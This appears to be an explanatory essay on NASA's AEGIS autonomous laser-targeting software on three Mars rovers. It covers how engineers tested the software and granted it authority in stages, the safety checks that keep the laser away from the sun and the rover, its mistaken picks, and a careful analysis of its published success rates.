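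Three groups reviewed the code: the AEGIS developers, the mission's flight-software developers, and JPL programmers who knew little about how either system worked internally. The engineers then stopped changing the code and ran it on simulators of the rover's electronics, then on a full set of rover hardware in a building-sized sandbox. They gave AEGIS unusual settings, reduced the memory available to it and interrupted it partway through a run. In each case, it had to either work or stop cleanly, and it could not harm the rover. A review board examined the results before the mission approved the upload.

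The way the engineers installed AEGIS probably also limited the risk. They wrote it as a module separate from the flight software, and the rover loaded it before each use, which took less than 30 seconds. The module stayed in memory only until the rover's computer shut down, which happened several times a sol, so a fault in it was unlikely to last long.

The engineers uploaded AEGIS in December 2009 and tested its parts over the next few months. The final checkout, on sol 2172 in March 2010, was the first time all the parts ran together on Mars. Opportunity was near Concepción crater, among loose rocks thrown out by the impact, and the team had set AEGIS to look for large, dark ones. Estlin and colleagues judged that all ten top-ranked candidates fitted that description, and the colour pictures captured the top-ranked rock well.

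### Curiosity

AEGIS could do more damage on Curiosity because it would be aiming a laser. It also added about 21,000 lines of code to the rover's 3.8 million lines of flight software, according to JPL. Tara Estlin told Astronomy that the hardest part of adapting AEGIS was fitting it into this more complicated system without interfering with anything else.

AEGIS was installed more than a year late. In 2014, Estlin and colleagues expected to upload it late that summer, but the date slipped to early 2015. In November 2014, ChemCam's autofocus developed a fault, which delayed the final tests. Estlin and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the repair changed ChemCam's own software but required no changes to AEGIS. They then planned to upload AEGIS that August, and it reached the rover in October. At least part of the delay therefore came from a broken instrument, so the late start is poor evidence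 that scientists resisted the software.

By then, the engineers had tested AEGIS on a working copy of Curiosity at JPL. The tests showed that the software's safety checks worked and that it could run alongside the rover's usual background tasks.

During checkouts on Mars, the engineers gave AEGIS authority in steps. Francis and Estlin describe a series of experiments in which AEGIS first processed images and selected targets under various conditions. The engineers then gradually let it act on its selections, until it could choose a target, point ChemCam at it and fire the laser in the pattern of a normal measurement. With this order, a bad choice in an early round has no consequences, and the engineers can study it before allowing the next step.

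By early December 2015, Curiosity was collecting ChemCam data on targets that AEGIS had picked. In a status report from early 2016, Francis and colleagues gave two examples: close-up aiming on sol 1184 and a choice of rocks in a navigation image on sol 1187. They described performance with both cameras as very positive but gave no figures.

The checkouts ended by February 2016. They took several months partly because the engineers assessed each round before starting the next, but Francis and Estlin stress that the tests also had to fit around the science. In January, for instance, the rover was busy with a long-planned campaign at the Bagnold Dunes. The length of the checkouts therefore doesn't show how cautious the mission was. AEGIS went into routine use in May, after the engineers had trained the mission's scientists, the rover's operators and the ChemCam team.

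### Keeping the laser away from the sun and the rover

Sunlight can burn the inside of ChemCam if its telescope points at the sun. *Operations approach for keeping the Mars Science Laboratory ChemCam instrument safe* (Peret, Gasnault and colleagues, 2023) explains that how quickly this happens depends on the telescope's focus. With the focus set to about 2 metres, sunlight spreads out inside the instrument, which can safely follow the sun for up to three minutes. At other settings, including the one needed to measure a rock 5 metres away, the light can concentrate on the optical fibre or the camera sensor and cause severe damage within seconds.

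For these settings, the rover's flight software requires the sun to stay at least 13 degrees from the telescope's line of sight. Of those, 5 degrees are for the instrument's sensitivity, 3 for safety and 5 for possible error in the rover's estimate of its own orientation. The software adds another 4 degrees so that, if the mast jams while pointing at the sky, the team has at least 16 sols to fix it before the sun drifts into view. The mast also can't point anywhere the sun will be in the next 24 hours.

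The software always allows aims more than 17 degrees below horizontal. With the instrument about 2 metres up, that covers flat ground out to roughly 7 metres, about as far as the laser reaches. The rover still needs the rule because a rock on a rising slope can be above that angle, and then whether the software allows the aim depends on the sun's position.

AEGIS has its own checks, meant to keep it from choosing a target that would break the rule. On Curiosity, the planners first make sure the source image covers an area safe from the sun. AEGIS then ignores targets near the edge of the image, because the grid of laser points might extend beyond the area the planners checked. The planners can also limit how far the mast may turn or tilt for the follow-up measurement. On Perseverance, AEGIS checks each candidate against the sun's current position and the zones the operators have marked as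 safe.

The laser must also never hit the rover. It leaves small pits even in SuperCam's titanium calibration target, and it typically fires 300 times at each rock. On sol 2325 of Opportunity's mission, AEGIS mistakenly picked a piece of cabling on the rover's deck as its top target. The cabling stuck out slightly past the area the software was set to ignore. Opportunity was only taking pictures, so the mistake did no harm, but a laser aimed at the same spot could have damaged the cable.

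On Curiosity and Perseverance, AEGIS checks targets against a three-dimensional model of the rover, with the suspension and arm set to their current positions. Curiosity's engineers found that checking only the centre of a target wasn't enough, because a grid of laser points centred on a nearby rock could still overlap a wheel. AEGIS therefore enlarges each target by the size of the grid and rejects it if any of the enlarged area touches the rover.

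Perseverance also rejects a stored target if the wheels or arm have moved since AEGIS chose it. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the arm has moved, it may be between the laser and the rock. If the rover has driven, the target's position relative to the rover and the sun has changed, so the earlier checks no longer apply.

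The rover's flight software backs up all these checks by testing every command, whether it comes from AEGIS or a person. On Perseverance, it prevents SuperCam from pointing near the sun unless the focus is in its safe position, and prevents the focus from moving while the instrument points near the sun. It also blocks the laser if the beam would pass through the rover or a safety margin around it.

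AEGIS's own checks mainly save science time, while the flight software protects the hardware. AEGIS can pick another rock if it rules out a dangerous candidate, but if the flight software has to block a command, the rover stays safe and loses all or part of the observation. The scientists therefore didn't have to trust AEGIS with the instrument any more than they trusted a planner who might make a mistake.

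JPL says that no AEGIS command on Perseverance has ever triggered the flight software's protections, and it counted 293 AEGIS targets on that rover by May 2026. This is a good record, but it can't by itself show that such errors are extremely rare. If each target is treated as an independent trial, zero failures in 293 is still consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 100 (dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough 95% upper limit). Even that rate would be tolerable because the flight software's protections act as a second layer of safety.

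### Safe choices and useful ones

These tests are much less useful for judging whether scientists would want the targets AEGIS picked. For the regression tests on Opportunity, the engineers adjusted AEGIS until they were satisfied with its performance on the 246 images, then recorded its output as the expected result. After that, a test passed if the software gave the same output again. This is a good way to catch accidental changes, but if the recorded output had included a rock that a geologist would find dull, the test would have passed whenever AEGIS chose that rock again.

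The checkouts on Mars came closer, since AEGIS was working on ground nobody had prepared for it. On sol 2172, it found the large, dark rocks the team had asked for, but this shows only that AEGIS followed its instructions in one scene with plenty of suitable rocks. Scientists had to look at the results over many stops to find out whether such rocks were worth the time and power.

Raymond Francis drew a similar distinction in EnterpriseAI's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Lands on Mars* (2021), saying that developers who want people to accept an autonomous system have to show either that it is productive for science or that it is safe and effective for the spacecraft. In May 2016, scientists on the Curiosity team had good reason to believe that AEGIS wouldn't break ChemCam, but they had seen only a few months of test runs to help them judge its choice of rocks.

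### Perseverance

The Perseverance team could reuse some of the testing from Curiosity. They added new tests in software and on a nearly complete copy of the rover, and reviewed the first runs on Mars in detail.

The SuperCam team also began its tests on Mars with the laser off. Roger Wiens, who led the team, describes the tests in NASA's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap*. From March 2022, AEGIS chose targets and SuperCam only photographed them, which let the team see where the laser would have hit. The team adjusted several settings between tests. On sol 442, AEGIS picked two rocks and SuperCam fired at them for the first time.

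Francis and colleagues give these dates:

| Sol | Planning date | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 383 | 18 March 2022 | First test on Mars |
| 442 | 16 May 2022 | Last test of the series |
| 449 | 24 May 2022 | First use of the basic version by the operations team |
| 698 | 2 February 2023 | First use of the expanded version |

Other sources give slightly different dates for first use. JPL's *Perseverance's SuperCam Uses AEGIS For the First Time* (2022) puts the first laser targets on 18 May, two days after the table's date for the same sol. The table shows when the team planned each activity, while JPL gives the date the rover carried it out. JPL also counts the successful test on sol 442 as first use, whereas Francis and colleagues count the operations team's first run a week later. Matthew Brand, a SuperCam engineer at Los Alamos, matches 2 February 2023 with sol 697 instead of 698. Counting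 forward from sol 442 puts both sols a couple of days later than that, so his date may also be a planning date.

According to Brand, the engineers nicknamed the basic version AEGIS-Lite and the expanded one AEGIS-Heavy. AEGIS-Lite came with standardised commands, and AEGIS-Heavy let planners adjust the settings of both AEGIS and the SuperCam measurements. The stages on Perseverance limited what the software could do, as they had on Curiosity, and also what people could ask it to do. This presumably left fewer combinations to test and fewer ways to make a mistake.

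This happened much later than the developers had expected. In 2018, Francis and Estlin wrote that the new rover would have AEGIS available from the start of its surface operations. By the time the rover landed on 18 February 2021, Francis had told EnterpriseAI that the team would begin using AEGIS "a little bit after landing". The operations team first used it 15 months later.

SuperCam was firing its laser at rocks by 2 March 2021, so the instrument can't have been the main obstacle to using AEGIS. The tests on Mars lasted only about two months, but they didn't start until 13 months after the landing.

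In their later accounts, the developers list the dates but don't explain the gap. Most likely, the mission had more urgent work. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the team largely discarded Curiosity's planning tools and built new ones almost from scratch, designed around the onboard planner that would eventually let Perseverance adjust its own schedule. Six months before landing, the team had only just worked out how much work remained for basic operations. Four months before landing, packaging the commands for one plan still took at least two hours, although the whole planning shift was supposed to last five. The team dropped many of Curiosity's practices or postponed them, usually for years.

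Hazelrig and colleagues don't list AEGIS among the things the team postponed, so this remains an inference. It fits how AEGIS works on Perseverance. Planners have to check every plan for arm movements and drives that would invalidate a stored target, and they needed working tools and procedures to do that. Some of the same people were also involved, including Dan Gaines, who had led the flight-software work on AEGIS for Curiosity and also worked on the flight software for Perseverance's new onboard planner.

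## How the teams learned what AEGIS would pick

Once AEGIS was running on Mars, scientists could compare what they had asked for with what the rover picked. The mismatches were the most useful, because they usually came from scenes the team hadn't prepared for. The engineers who built AEGIS reported nearly all the published cases. They had no reason to invent embarrassing mistakes, but they may not have published every one.

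### Opportunity over bare soil

AEGIS ranks candidates against each other, and its score has no pass mark. If a picture contains only poor candidates, the best of them still wins unless a filter removes it. Estlin and colleagues list sixteen runs on Opportunity, and in five of them the picture showed mainly soil:

| Sol | What the team asked for | What AEGIS found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2204 | Large | Ten features in the rover's wheel tracks |
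| 2325 | Dark | Two false targets, with the rover's own cabling ranked first |
| 2332 | Dark | Nothing |
| 2407 | Large and dark | Nothing |
| 2428 | Dark | One rock and seven false targets, with one near the horizon ranked first |

On sol 2204, Opportunity's drive failed partway through a turn, so the rover stopped somewhere the team hadn't expected. The source image contained wheel tracks but no rocks. All ten of AEGIS's targets were bits of soil that the wheels had pressed together, probably because pressed soil has sharp, shaded edges that Rockster can join into outlines. The engineers already knew that AEGIS could pick tracks, but leaving the expected tracks out of the search area works only if the rover stops where the team expects.

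Estlin and colleagues point out that tracks can be reasonable targets, because Spirit and Opportunity made some interesting discoveries in soil that their wheels had disturbed. But the team had asked for large rocks, and AEGIS had no information about those discoveries, so it would have been luck if the tracks had turned out to be interesting.

On sol 2325, the team asked for dark targets, with no preference for size. The deck mask left a bit of cabling uncovered. The cabling had a closed outline, and with no significant rocks in the scene, AEGIS ranked it first.

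On sol 2428, the team again had AEGIS rank targets by darkness alone, and let it consider outlines of fewer than 25 pixels. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels in Opportunity's navigation images is about 2 centimetres across on a rock 5 metres away, but nearly 40 centimetres across on one 100 metres away, so a dark speck near the horizon could be almost anything. The top-ranked target there was a false detection, and so were most of the others.

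The engineers changed the settings after these last two runs to prevent similar mistakes. The obvious remedy is to raise the minimum size, although this also removes real rocks that are small or far away. Including size in the score probably helps too, because false detections are often tiny. In the ten runs where the team did so, the wheel tracks were the only wrong top pick, but this isn't strong evidence because there were few runs and the ground varied between them.

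Opportunity's scientists could reasonably have concluded from these runs that AEGIS was most likely to make a strange choice when there were few good targets. They would also have learned that AEGIS could be right to find no targets, as on sols 2332 and 2407, when the picture showed only soil.

### Shadows and bright bedrock on Curiosity

On Curiosity, AEGIS sometimes included a rock's shadow in the rock's outline, according to *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets* (Emspak, 2017). This happens because the edge between a shadow and sunlit ground is often sharper than the edge between the rock and its shadow, so the Rockster algorithm can easily follow the wrong one.

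Including the shadow in the outline lowers the average brightness inside it, so a light rock could rank below a duller one. It can also shift AEGIS's aim point, so that some of the laser shots land on shaded soil beside the rock. The engineers don't seem to have published a specific fix. Scientists could still allow for the problem, since it should be worst when the sun is low and shadows are long, as they often are by the end of a drive.

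AEGIS made an early successful choice on sol 1400, in July 2016, after the rover had driven about 13 metres. According to JPL, the team had set AEGIS to prefer bright outcrop to darker rocks because the darker rocks in that area tended to be loose. AEGIS picked a light patch of bedrock. Within half an hour of the source image being taken, ChemCam had fired its laser at a grid of nine points on the patch and photographed the result.

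The laser data suggested that the patch belonged to the Stimson sandstone, a rock unit on lower Mount Sharp, the mountain Curiosity is climbing. Much of the team's interest at the time was in a different unit, the Murray formation. Emspak reports that the scientists used AEGIS to sample Murray mudstone after each drive to see whether its chemistry changed along the route. Such changes could reveal how the water that deposited the mudstone had changed.

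The settings, however, could only specify bright outcrop, so the scientists needed the laser results to find out which rock unit AEGIS had targeted. On sol 1400 the team could have predicted with some confidence that AEGIS would pick bright bedrock, but not which formation it would come from.

### Light regolith and an unwelcome sunset on Perseverance

Perseverance's default scene profile is set to find light-toned outcrop. Francis and colleagues report that where there is little or no outcrop, AEGIS commonly picks a float rock, a loose rock lying on the surface. It sometimes picks plain regolith instead, usually where the few float rocks are small, dark or in shadow.

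These choices are easy to explain after the fact. The edges that Rockster finds around neighbouring rocks can join up and enclose a patch of bare ground. That patch outscores the rocks because it is lighter.

Francis and colleagues say that this happens in a small minority of cases. It happens more often where rocks are sparse and, it seems, where the regolith looks rough. They suspect that rough ground gives Rockster more edges that it can close into outlines.

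The team has kept this profile as its default anyway, which seems sensible. A preference for dark rocks would help in these scenes but do worse wherever there was light bedrock, and planners have to choose the settings before they see the ground. Even a wrong pick gives SuperCam a valid measurement of the regolith, which its scientists sometimes target themselves.

In a small number of runs, AEGIS has rejected every candidate. In one unusual case, Perseverance had been driving in autonav, a mode in which the rover finds its own safe path to a goal. It stopped on a slope with the camera pointing west for the source image, and the slope tilted the camera up far enough to bring the sun into view. Rockster found very few targets in such poor light, and AEGIS rejected them all because their distance estimates weren't good enough.

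The team solved the problem without changing the software. For the rest of that drive campaign, they aimed the source image so that it would usually point away from the west, even though autonav made the rover's final heading uncertain.

The failed drive on sol 2204 and this one both gave AEGIS a picture that the planners hadn't expected. Even a scientist who knows the scene profile perfectly can be surprised by the pick if the rover stops in the wrong place or faces the wrong way, so predicting the pick on any rover requires first predicting what the picture will show.

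### Manuals, training and pictures of the results

Opportunity's engineers prepared standard profiles for common requests, such as outcrop or loose rocks. They also wrote manuals and provided software tools to help planners choose the preferences and filters for each run, so the teams didn't have to learn everything from mistakes.

Curiosity's developers don't seem to have published what their training for scientists and operators covered, or tested whether people could predict the software's choices after it. The engineers could have tested this simply by showing scientists some source images, asking which rock AEGIS would choose, and comparing the answers with its actual picks.

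After each run, Opportunity's scientists had only some statistics and at most ten target positions. If AEGIS left out an obvious boulder, they couldn't tell from the positions alone whether Rockster had missed it, a filter had removed it, or it had ranked below the top ten. The engineers could presumably have found out by running the same software on the same picture on Earth.

On sol 2292, AEGIS returned no targets because it had reached its time limit, so there may still have been rocks in view. The team would have needed the run statistics to distinguish this from the empty results over bare soil.

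The pictures that the team later published from Curiosity are much more informative. They show every outline that Rockster found, and NASA's *A.I. laser targeting* explains the colours:

- **Blue outline:** AEGIS rejected the target.
- **Red outline:** AEGIS kept the target for ranking.
- **Green shading:** the top-ranked target.
- **Orange shading:** the second-ranked target, if there is one.

A scientist can use a picture like this to work out why AEGIS didn't choose a particular rock. If the rock has no outline, Rockster never found it. If the outline is blue, a filter or safety check removed it, and if it is red but unshaded, other rocks scored higher. The remedy differs in each case. For example, changing the ranking weights won't make AEGIS choose a rock that Rockster didn't find.

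Yirka (2017), in *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously*, reproduces several of these pictures, from sols 1400 to 1660. It also includes close-ups from pointing refinement, which show where people had aimed the laser and where AEGIS moved the aim. The team published these pictures to explain the software to outsiders, so the images don't show how often Curiosity's scientists looked at similar ones during ordinary planning.

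On Perseverance, AEGIS's picks appear in the software that the team uses to select its own targets. NASA published a view from this software showing the rover's first two AEGIS laser targets, each with a label. The label AEGIS_0442B means the second target that AEGIS chose on sol 442. Rocks that people choose usually get place names, such as the ones from Shenandoah National Park that the team was using that month, so AEGIS's choices are easy to recognize. Francis and colleagues say that the team regularly presents and discusses these targets in science meetings.

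The 2023 upgrade on Perseverance let AEGIS target up to five rocks at a time, according to NASA's *SuperCam Gains New Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with AEGIS Upgrade*. When it measures several, scientists see more of its ranking than its top choice. The upgrade also let AEGIS target rocks in front of the rover as well as to its right, giving planners more control over where it searched.

In April 2025, Curiosity received a version of AEGIS that chooses its target well before ChemCam measures it, according to a NASA mission update. The team would know the choice in time to write the weekend plan, so scientists could take it into account when picking their own targets, without having to guess. The update doesn't mention whether scientists could cancel a choice they disliked.

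JPL says its engineers are working to give operators more flexibility over where the source image points, what type of target AEGIS looks for and the shape of the laser's grid.

### Keeping one profile over changing ground

People learn to predict AEGIS's picks faster if its settings stay the same. If two runs with the same settings profile lead to different kinds of target, the difference must come from the scene, such as the ground, the light or the camera's direction. If the planners also changed the profile, it is much harder to tell what caused the difference.

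Opportunity's team used five profiles in its first sixteen runs, spread over more than 400 sols. No profile ran more than five times, so the scientists had little chance to become familiar with any of them. Perseverance's scientists have had one default profile for a long time, so they have been able to learn its fairly simple pattern. AEGIS usually picks light bedrock if there is some, often a float rock if there isn't, and occasionally regolith.

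However, this pattern is only a shortcut and can suddenly fail if the rover drives onto darker bedrock or rough ground with few rocks, even though nothing in AEGIS has changed.

Rare mistakes are also hard to learn from. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 run in 20 ended on regolith. A scientist who followed 20 independent runs would have about a 36% chance of never seeing it happen. Actual regolith picks cluster in particular terrain, so someone who joined during a long drive over good outcrop could follow many more runs without seeing one, and might then expect too much of AEGIS at the next sandy stop.

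The team can change the profile when it expects new terrain. In their 2016 status report on Curiosity, Francis and colleagues gave outcrop, dark float rocks and light float rocks as examples of targets scientists could request in any run. But the planners have to recognise the need for a change before the drive, from images taken from a distance or from orbit, and the ground may look different when the rover arrives.

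Some of the surprises were good. Engineers originally built Rockster to find loose rocks on sand or gravel, but Francis and Estlin wrote in 2018 that it had proved "remarkably versatile" at finding other kinds of target. Early users may well have at first expected too little of it on bedrock.

### What scientists wrote about the picks

Members of the Curiosity team describe their plans on a public mission blog, and the posts often mention AEGIS. Their remarks on individual picks are usually very short.

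In *Sols 1516-1520*, a post from late 2016, planetary scientist Ryan Anderson of the ChemCam team describes a drive that ended in a sandy place. In the next plan, the team scheduled Mastcam, the rover's colour camera, to photograph the target that AEGIS had picked after the drive. The scientists also chose several targets of their own to study the sand, so if AEGIS had picked sand, they might not have thought it a bad choice.

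Several other posts mention colour photographs of AEGIS targets. Roger Wiens, writing about a stop near Vera Rubin Ridge, listed one of a target that AEGIS had picked over the weekend. NASA's plan for sol 4523, in April 2025, included another. Curiosity's navigation cameras take only greyscale images, so the colour Mastcam pictures give scientists information that AEGIS didn't have when it chose. They can use the pictures to check whether a bright patch was the rock they wanted.

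According to Anderson's post, Mastcam also photographed the targets that people chose, because a laser measurement is easier to interpret with a picture of its surroundings. The photographs of AEGIS's targets therefore don't show that the team was suspicious of the software. Inspecting its choices was a by-product of ordinary scientific work, which may be why the team kept doing it.

The most revealing description of a pick is probably in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4941-4947* (Padgett, 2026), a post by Deborah Padgett, who works on Curiosity's operations at JPL. The post describes a drive of about 11 metres to the boundary between a smooth, sandy area and rougher bedrock. Pictures taken on arrival showed a field of bedrock with fine, striped layers. AEGIS took its source image on sol 4942, and ChemCam measured the selection on sol 4943. Padgett calls the selection a "soil and rock target".

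A geologist would probably have preferred clean bedrock to this mixed target, since there was plenty of bedrock nearby. Sand filled the cracks between the slabs, so a grid of laser points could easily have covered both rock and sand. Rockster may have outlined rock and soil together, or the source image may have covered less bedrock than the wider panoramas. Padgett doesn't say whether the team was disappointed, and a public blog would be an unlikely place for complaints.

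Another post from 2026 describes a day when the team could predict very little. The rover's data had arrived late, and the team didn't know exactly where Curiosity was. Susanne Schwenzer, a planetary mineralogist at the Open University in Britain who was leading the geology planning, writes that "we first thought about AEGIS" (Schwenzer 2026, *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852–4858*). The team put two AEGIS observations into the plan.

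Schwenzer didn't help to build the software, so this is one of the few remarks about it from an ordinary user. It suggests that the team knew AEGIS well enough to think of it first on an unusual day. It is weaker evidence of how well they could predict its picks, since the alternative was to fire the laser blind or measure no rocks with it. When the data arrived two days later, the scientists saw that the rover was among blocks of rock with polygon patterns on top, and they went back to choosing targets by eye.

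## How often AEGIS picked what scientists asked for

The AEGIS team mainly measures the software's choices by their preferred-target rate, the share that were the kind of material the scientists had asked for. The best-known figure is from Curiosity's first year with AEGIS. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports a rate of more than 93% over 2.5 kilometres of driving into new terrain, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting.

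The scientists wanted outcrop, according to a caption that Yirka reproduces from the journal's publisher. Every observation gave usable chemical data, even when AEGIS picked the wrong material, so a miss only meant that ChemCam had measured something the scientists wanted less.

### What the first-year figure measures

To calculate the rate, somebody had to judge whether each target was outcrop. This is easy for a clean slab of bedrock and harder for one that is half buried. Wagstaff and colleagues describe a candidate from sol 1685, a plate of layered rock partly covered by sand, where they thought the laser would probably have hit the sand. A target like that might count as outcrop if judged by its outline, but not if judged by where the laser landed. Neither the paper's abstract nor JPL's summaries give the team's rule or mention whether anyone outside the team checked the results.

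They also don't explain where the 24% comes from. The word "expected" suggests an estimate rather than a tally of real blind shots. The team could have measured how much of the ground in the source images was outcrop, which gives the chance that a random point would hit it, or checked what lay at the preset angle that blind targeting used. The answers may differ because planners aim the source image at ground where they expect rocks. The first method would measure what the software added after people had aimed the camera well, while the second would also count the benefit of the planners' aim as part of AEGIS's contribution.

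This hardly affects the main conclusion because the gap is so wide. If the true baseline were 48%, twice the published figure, AEGIS would still have nearly doubled the number of hits.

JPL counts 54 uses of AEGIS in this period. Two were for pointing refinement, so the software chose a target in 52 runs. Neither total can give a rate just above 93%. With 52 runs, 48 successes would be 92.3% and 49 would be 94.2%. With 54, the nearest possible rates are 92.6% and 94.4%. The team may have counted individual targets, since AEGIS sometimes picks two in one run, or left some runs out.

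The sample was small, whatever the exact count. If 50 of 54 picks were right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 82% to 97% using Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each pick as independent, while several stops on the same stretch of good bedrock are more like repeats of one easy test.

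### The first four years

JPL also gives figures for sols 1343 to 2830, from May 2016 to July 2020:

| Curiosity record | AEGIS | Expected from blind targeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First year, preferred material | over 93% | about 24% |
| First four years, preferred material | over 86% | under 20% |
| First four years, outcrop or other rock | over 90% | under 40% |

These figures are harder to check than the first-year result because their source is hard to trace. JPL credits them to "Verma 2020", presumably Vandi Verma, a JPL roboticist who worked on AEGIS, but gives no title. For other results, JPL cites "Verma 2023", which is probably Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rovers progress on Mars*.

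AEGIS seems to have done worse after its first year. If it was right 93% of the time that year and 86% of the time over all four years, its rate in the later years must have been somewhat below 86%. Wagstaff and colleagues wrote in 2020 that AEGIS had selected over 250 targets on Curiosity. As a rough estimate, if it selected exactly 250 and got 215 (86%) right, including 50 of the first 54, then it got 165 of the other 196 right, or 84%.

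With samples of this size, the drop from 93% to 84% could easily be luck. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least this wide would still appear more than one time in ten.

The task may also have become harder. The hit rate for blind targeting fell too, which suggests that the preferred material was scarcer along the later part of the route, or that the scientists were asking for something more specific. Relative to blind targeting, AEGIS seems to have improved slightly by one measure and declined by another. Its hit rate was about 3.9 times the blind rate in the first year and at least 4.3 times over the four years. But it avoided about 91% of the misses that blind targeting would have made in the first year, and only about 83% over the four years. I would put more weight on the second measure, since almost any targeting method can look impressive against a low baseline.

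Most of AEGIS's misses seem to have landed on soil. If 86 of every 100 picks were the preferred material and 90 were rock of any kind, then 4 were the wrong kind of rock and 10 weren't rock at all. This split is only approximate because the published rates are lower bounds.

AEGIS also seems to have done more than find rocks. About 95% of the rocks it chose were the preferred kind, compared with roughly half of the rocks that blind shots would have hit. Some of this difference may come from Rockster, if it outlines bedrock more readily than loose stones. The rest would come from the scientists' filters and ranking preferences.

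In 2020, a Curiosity scientist could have expected about six in seven of AEGIS's picks to be what the team had asked for. The rate varied from place to place, but JPL's summary doesn't break it down by terrain, so a scientist deciding whether to use AEGIS at a sandy stop couldn't get the rate for sandy stops from it.

Pointing refinement is a separate mode with much less data. Francis and Estlin wrote in March 2018 that it had improved the aim in every run so far, and that ChemCam would otherwise have missed the target in some cases. The team had used the mode only twice in the first year, so its success in every run may not mean much.

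### Opportunity's sixteen runs

Opportunity's record is smaller, but Estlin and colleagues published all sixteen runs. In thirteen of them AEGIS returned at least one target, and in about ten of those the top target was a rock or a piece of outcrop. The three clear errors were the wheel tracks, the rover's own cabling and the false target near the horizon.

The count is "about ten" because of sol 2304. The team had asked for dark targets, and AEGIS returned nine pieces of outcrop and one dark patch of soil. The published table doesn't give their order, and since darkness was the only thing AEGIS was ranking, the soil may well have come first. Giving AEGIS the benefit of the doubt, the same sixteen runs support several different success rates:

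| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rock on top, in runs that returned any target | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| A rock on top or a correct "no target", in all runs | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| A rock on top, in runs that returned at least one rock | 10 of 11 | 91% |
| Any returned target that was a rock | 97 of 117 | 83% |

If soil was the top target on sol 2304, the first two rates both fall to 69% and the third to 82%.

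The second row is probably the fairest summary of how the software behaved, because finding nothing was the right result on the two sols when the picture showed only soil. That row counts sol 2292 as a failure because AEGIS ran out of time. The third row leaves out the runs in which AEGIS found no rocks at all, including two of its three worst errors. It is still a reasonable measure of how well AEGIS ranks targets once it has found some rocks.

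The developers later gave a success rate of 90% for Opportunity, which could be consistent with the 77%. They may have used a narrower denominator, as in the third row, or later runs may have gone better. AEGIS would have needed 17 more successes in a row to raise 10 of 13 to 90% through new runs alone. That is plausible, because the engineers changed the settings after the errors on sols 2325 and 2428. Thirteen runs are also too few to rule out an underlying rate of 90% from the start, since the 95% interval for 10 of 13 is about 50% to 92%.

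None of these rates can be compared directly with Curiosity's. They count rocks, whereas the team had asked for large, dark or light rocks. Judged by what the team asked for, AEGIS might have scored higher in one case. On sol 2204 it was told only to find something large, and the pieces of churned soil may have been the largest things in view. The engineers thought the tracks could still count as false positives, because the team hadn't expected any in the picture. These sixteen runs also have no blind baseline, so we can't tell from them how much better AEGIS did than a preset angle would have.

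A correct choice didn't always produce an observation, either. On sols 2247 and 2278 AEGIS correctly chose outcrop, but an earlier fault in the drive stopped the mast from moving, so Opportunity took no close-up.

### No equivalent figure for Perseverance

Neither JPL's project page nor the 2024 paper by Francis and colleagues gives a preferred-target rate for Perseverance. The paper reports that AEGIS has performed well at selecting desirable targets over several new types of terrain, and that it measured regolith in "a small minority of cases".

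"A small minority" could mean 3% or 15%, and it covers only one kind of miss. Where there is little outcrop, AEGIS commonly picks a loose rock. That would be a miss by the standard of Curiosity's first year, but a success if any rock counts. If no outcrop was in view, a loose rock was probably the best choice available.

The team could work out a rate from its pictures of where the laser hit. A rate for Perseverance would be especially useful because the rover has kept one default profile for long periods, so changes in the rate would mostly reflect changes in the ground.

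### What the rate leaves out

A high preferred-target rate doesn't show that AEGIS chose the best rock in view. If the rover has ten slabs of bedrock in front of it and nine are ordinary, picking any of the ten counts as a success.

The best evidence on what it passes over comes from the study of novelty by Wagstaff and colleagues. Francis went through the candidates that Rockster had outlined on Curiosity between sols 1343 and 1703, and marked 108 that the science team might have considered new or interesting. They included layered plates, pale veins and unusually dark material. The researchers then took the 28 sols with at least one such target and checked how many were among each method's top two choices. The highest possible total was 54:

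| Method | Novel targets in the top two |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice among the candidates | 14.5 (average of ten trials) |
| AEGIS | 23 |
| Best novelty method | 34 |

AEGIS picked 43% of the novel targets it could have picked. More than half of the 28 sols fall in the year for which the team reported a preferred-target rate above 93%. AEGIS could therefore match the scientists' request nearly every time and still leave many of the most interesting rocks unmeasured.

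AEGIS picked novel targets more often than random choice would have, though nobody had designed it to look for novelty. One likely reason is that novel targets can also be what the team asked for. On sol 1400, the novel target was a notably light patch of bedrock, which matched the team's request, and AEGIS picked it. But on sol 1683, Rockster outlined eleven candidates, including two novel plates of eroded layers, and AEGIS chose neither plate.

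The comparison has some weaknesses. One person, who had led the deployment of AEGIS, marked the novel targets. The advantage of the novelty methods also depends on how they describe each target. The best method used brightness and shape together, but when the researchers used only brightness statistics, one method found 21 novel targets, fewer than AEGIS. A related study, *Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target Selection*, compared the same five methods in three scenarios, and AEGIS came third. I think these results are good evidence that AEGIS overlooks interesting rocks, but weaker evidence that a novelty program would reliably do better.

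Both studies considered only the rocks that Rockster had outlined, but the algorithm can miss remarkable objects. In *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images*, Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues ran Rockster on a picture that Curiosity's navigation camera had taken on sol 637, before the rover had AEGIS. Rockster outlined neither of the two large, dark meteorites in the scene, Lebanon and Littleton. When the researchers used a colour picture from Mastcam instead, every method they tried chose a meteorite.

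The meteorites are hard to see in greyscale, so a person would also have struggled to spot them in the navigation image. But if AEGIS had been running that day and had picked a decent slab of bedrock nearby, the slab would have counted as a success, and the success rate would not have reflected the two missed meteorites beside it.

The rate also doesn't measure how often AEGIS picks the targets geologists would pick. The 24% and 20% baselines are for firing without looking. A scientist deciding whether to wait a day and choose a target in person would learn more from comparing AEGIS's picks with the team's picks from the same images. The team could make that comparison by having several geologists choose targets from old source images without seeing AEGIS's picks, much as the OASIS researchers had planned to do with their software. No such study of AEGIS on Mars seems to have been published.

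## How often the three rover teams used AEGIS

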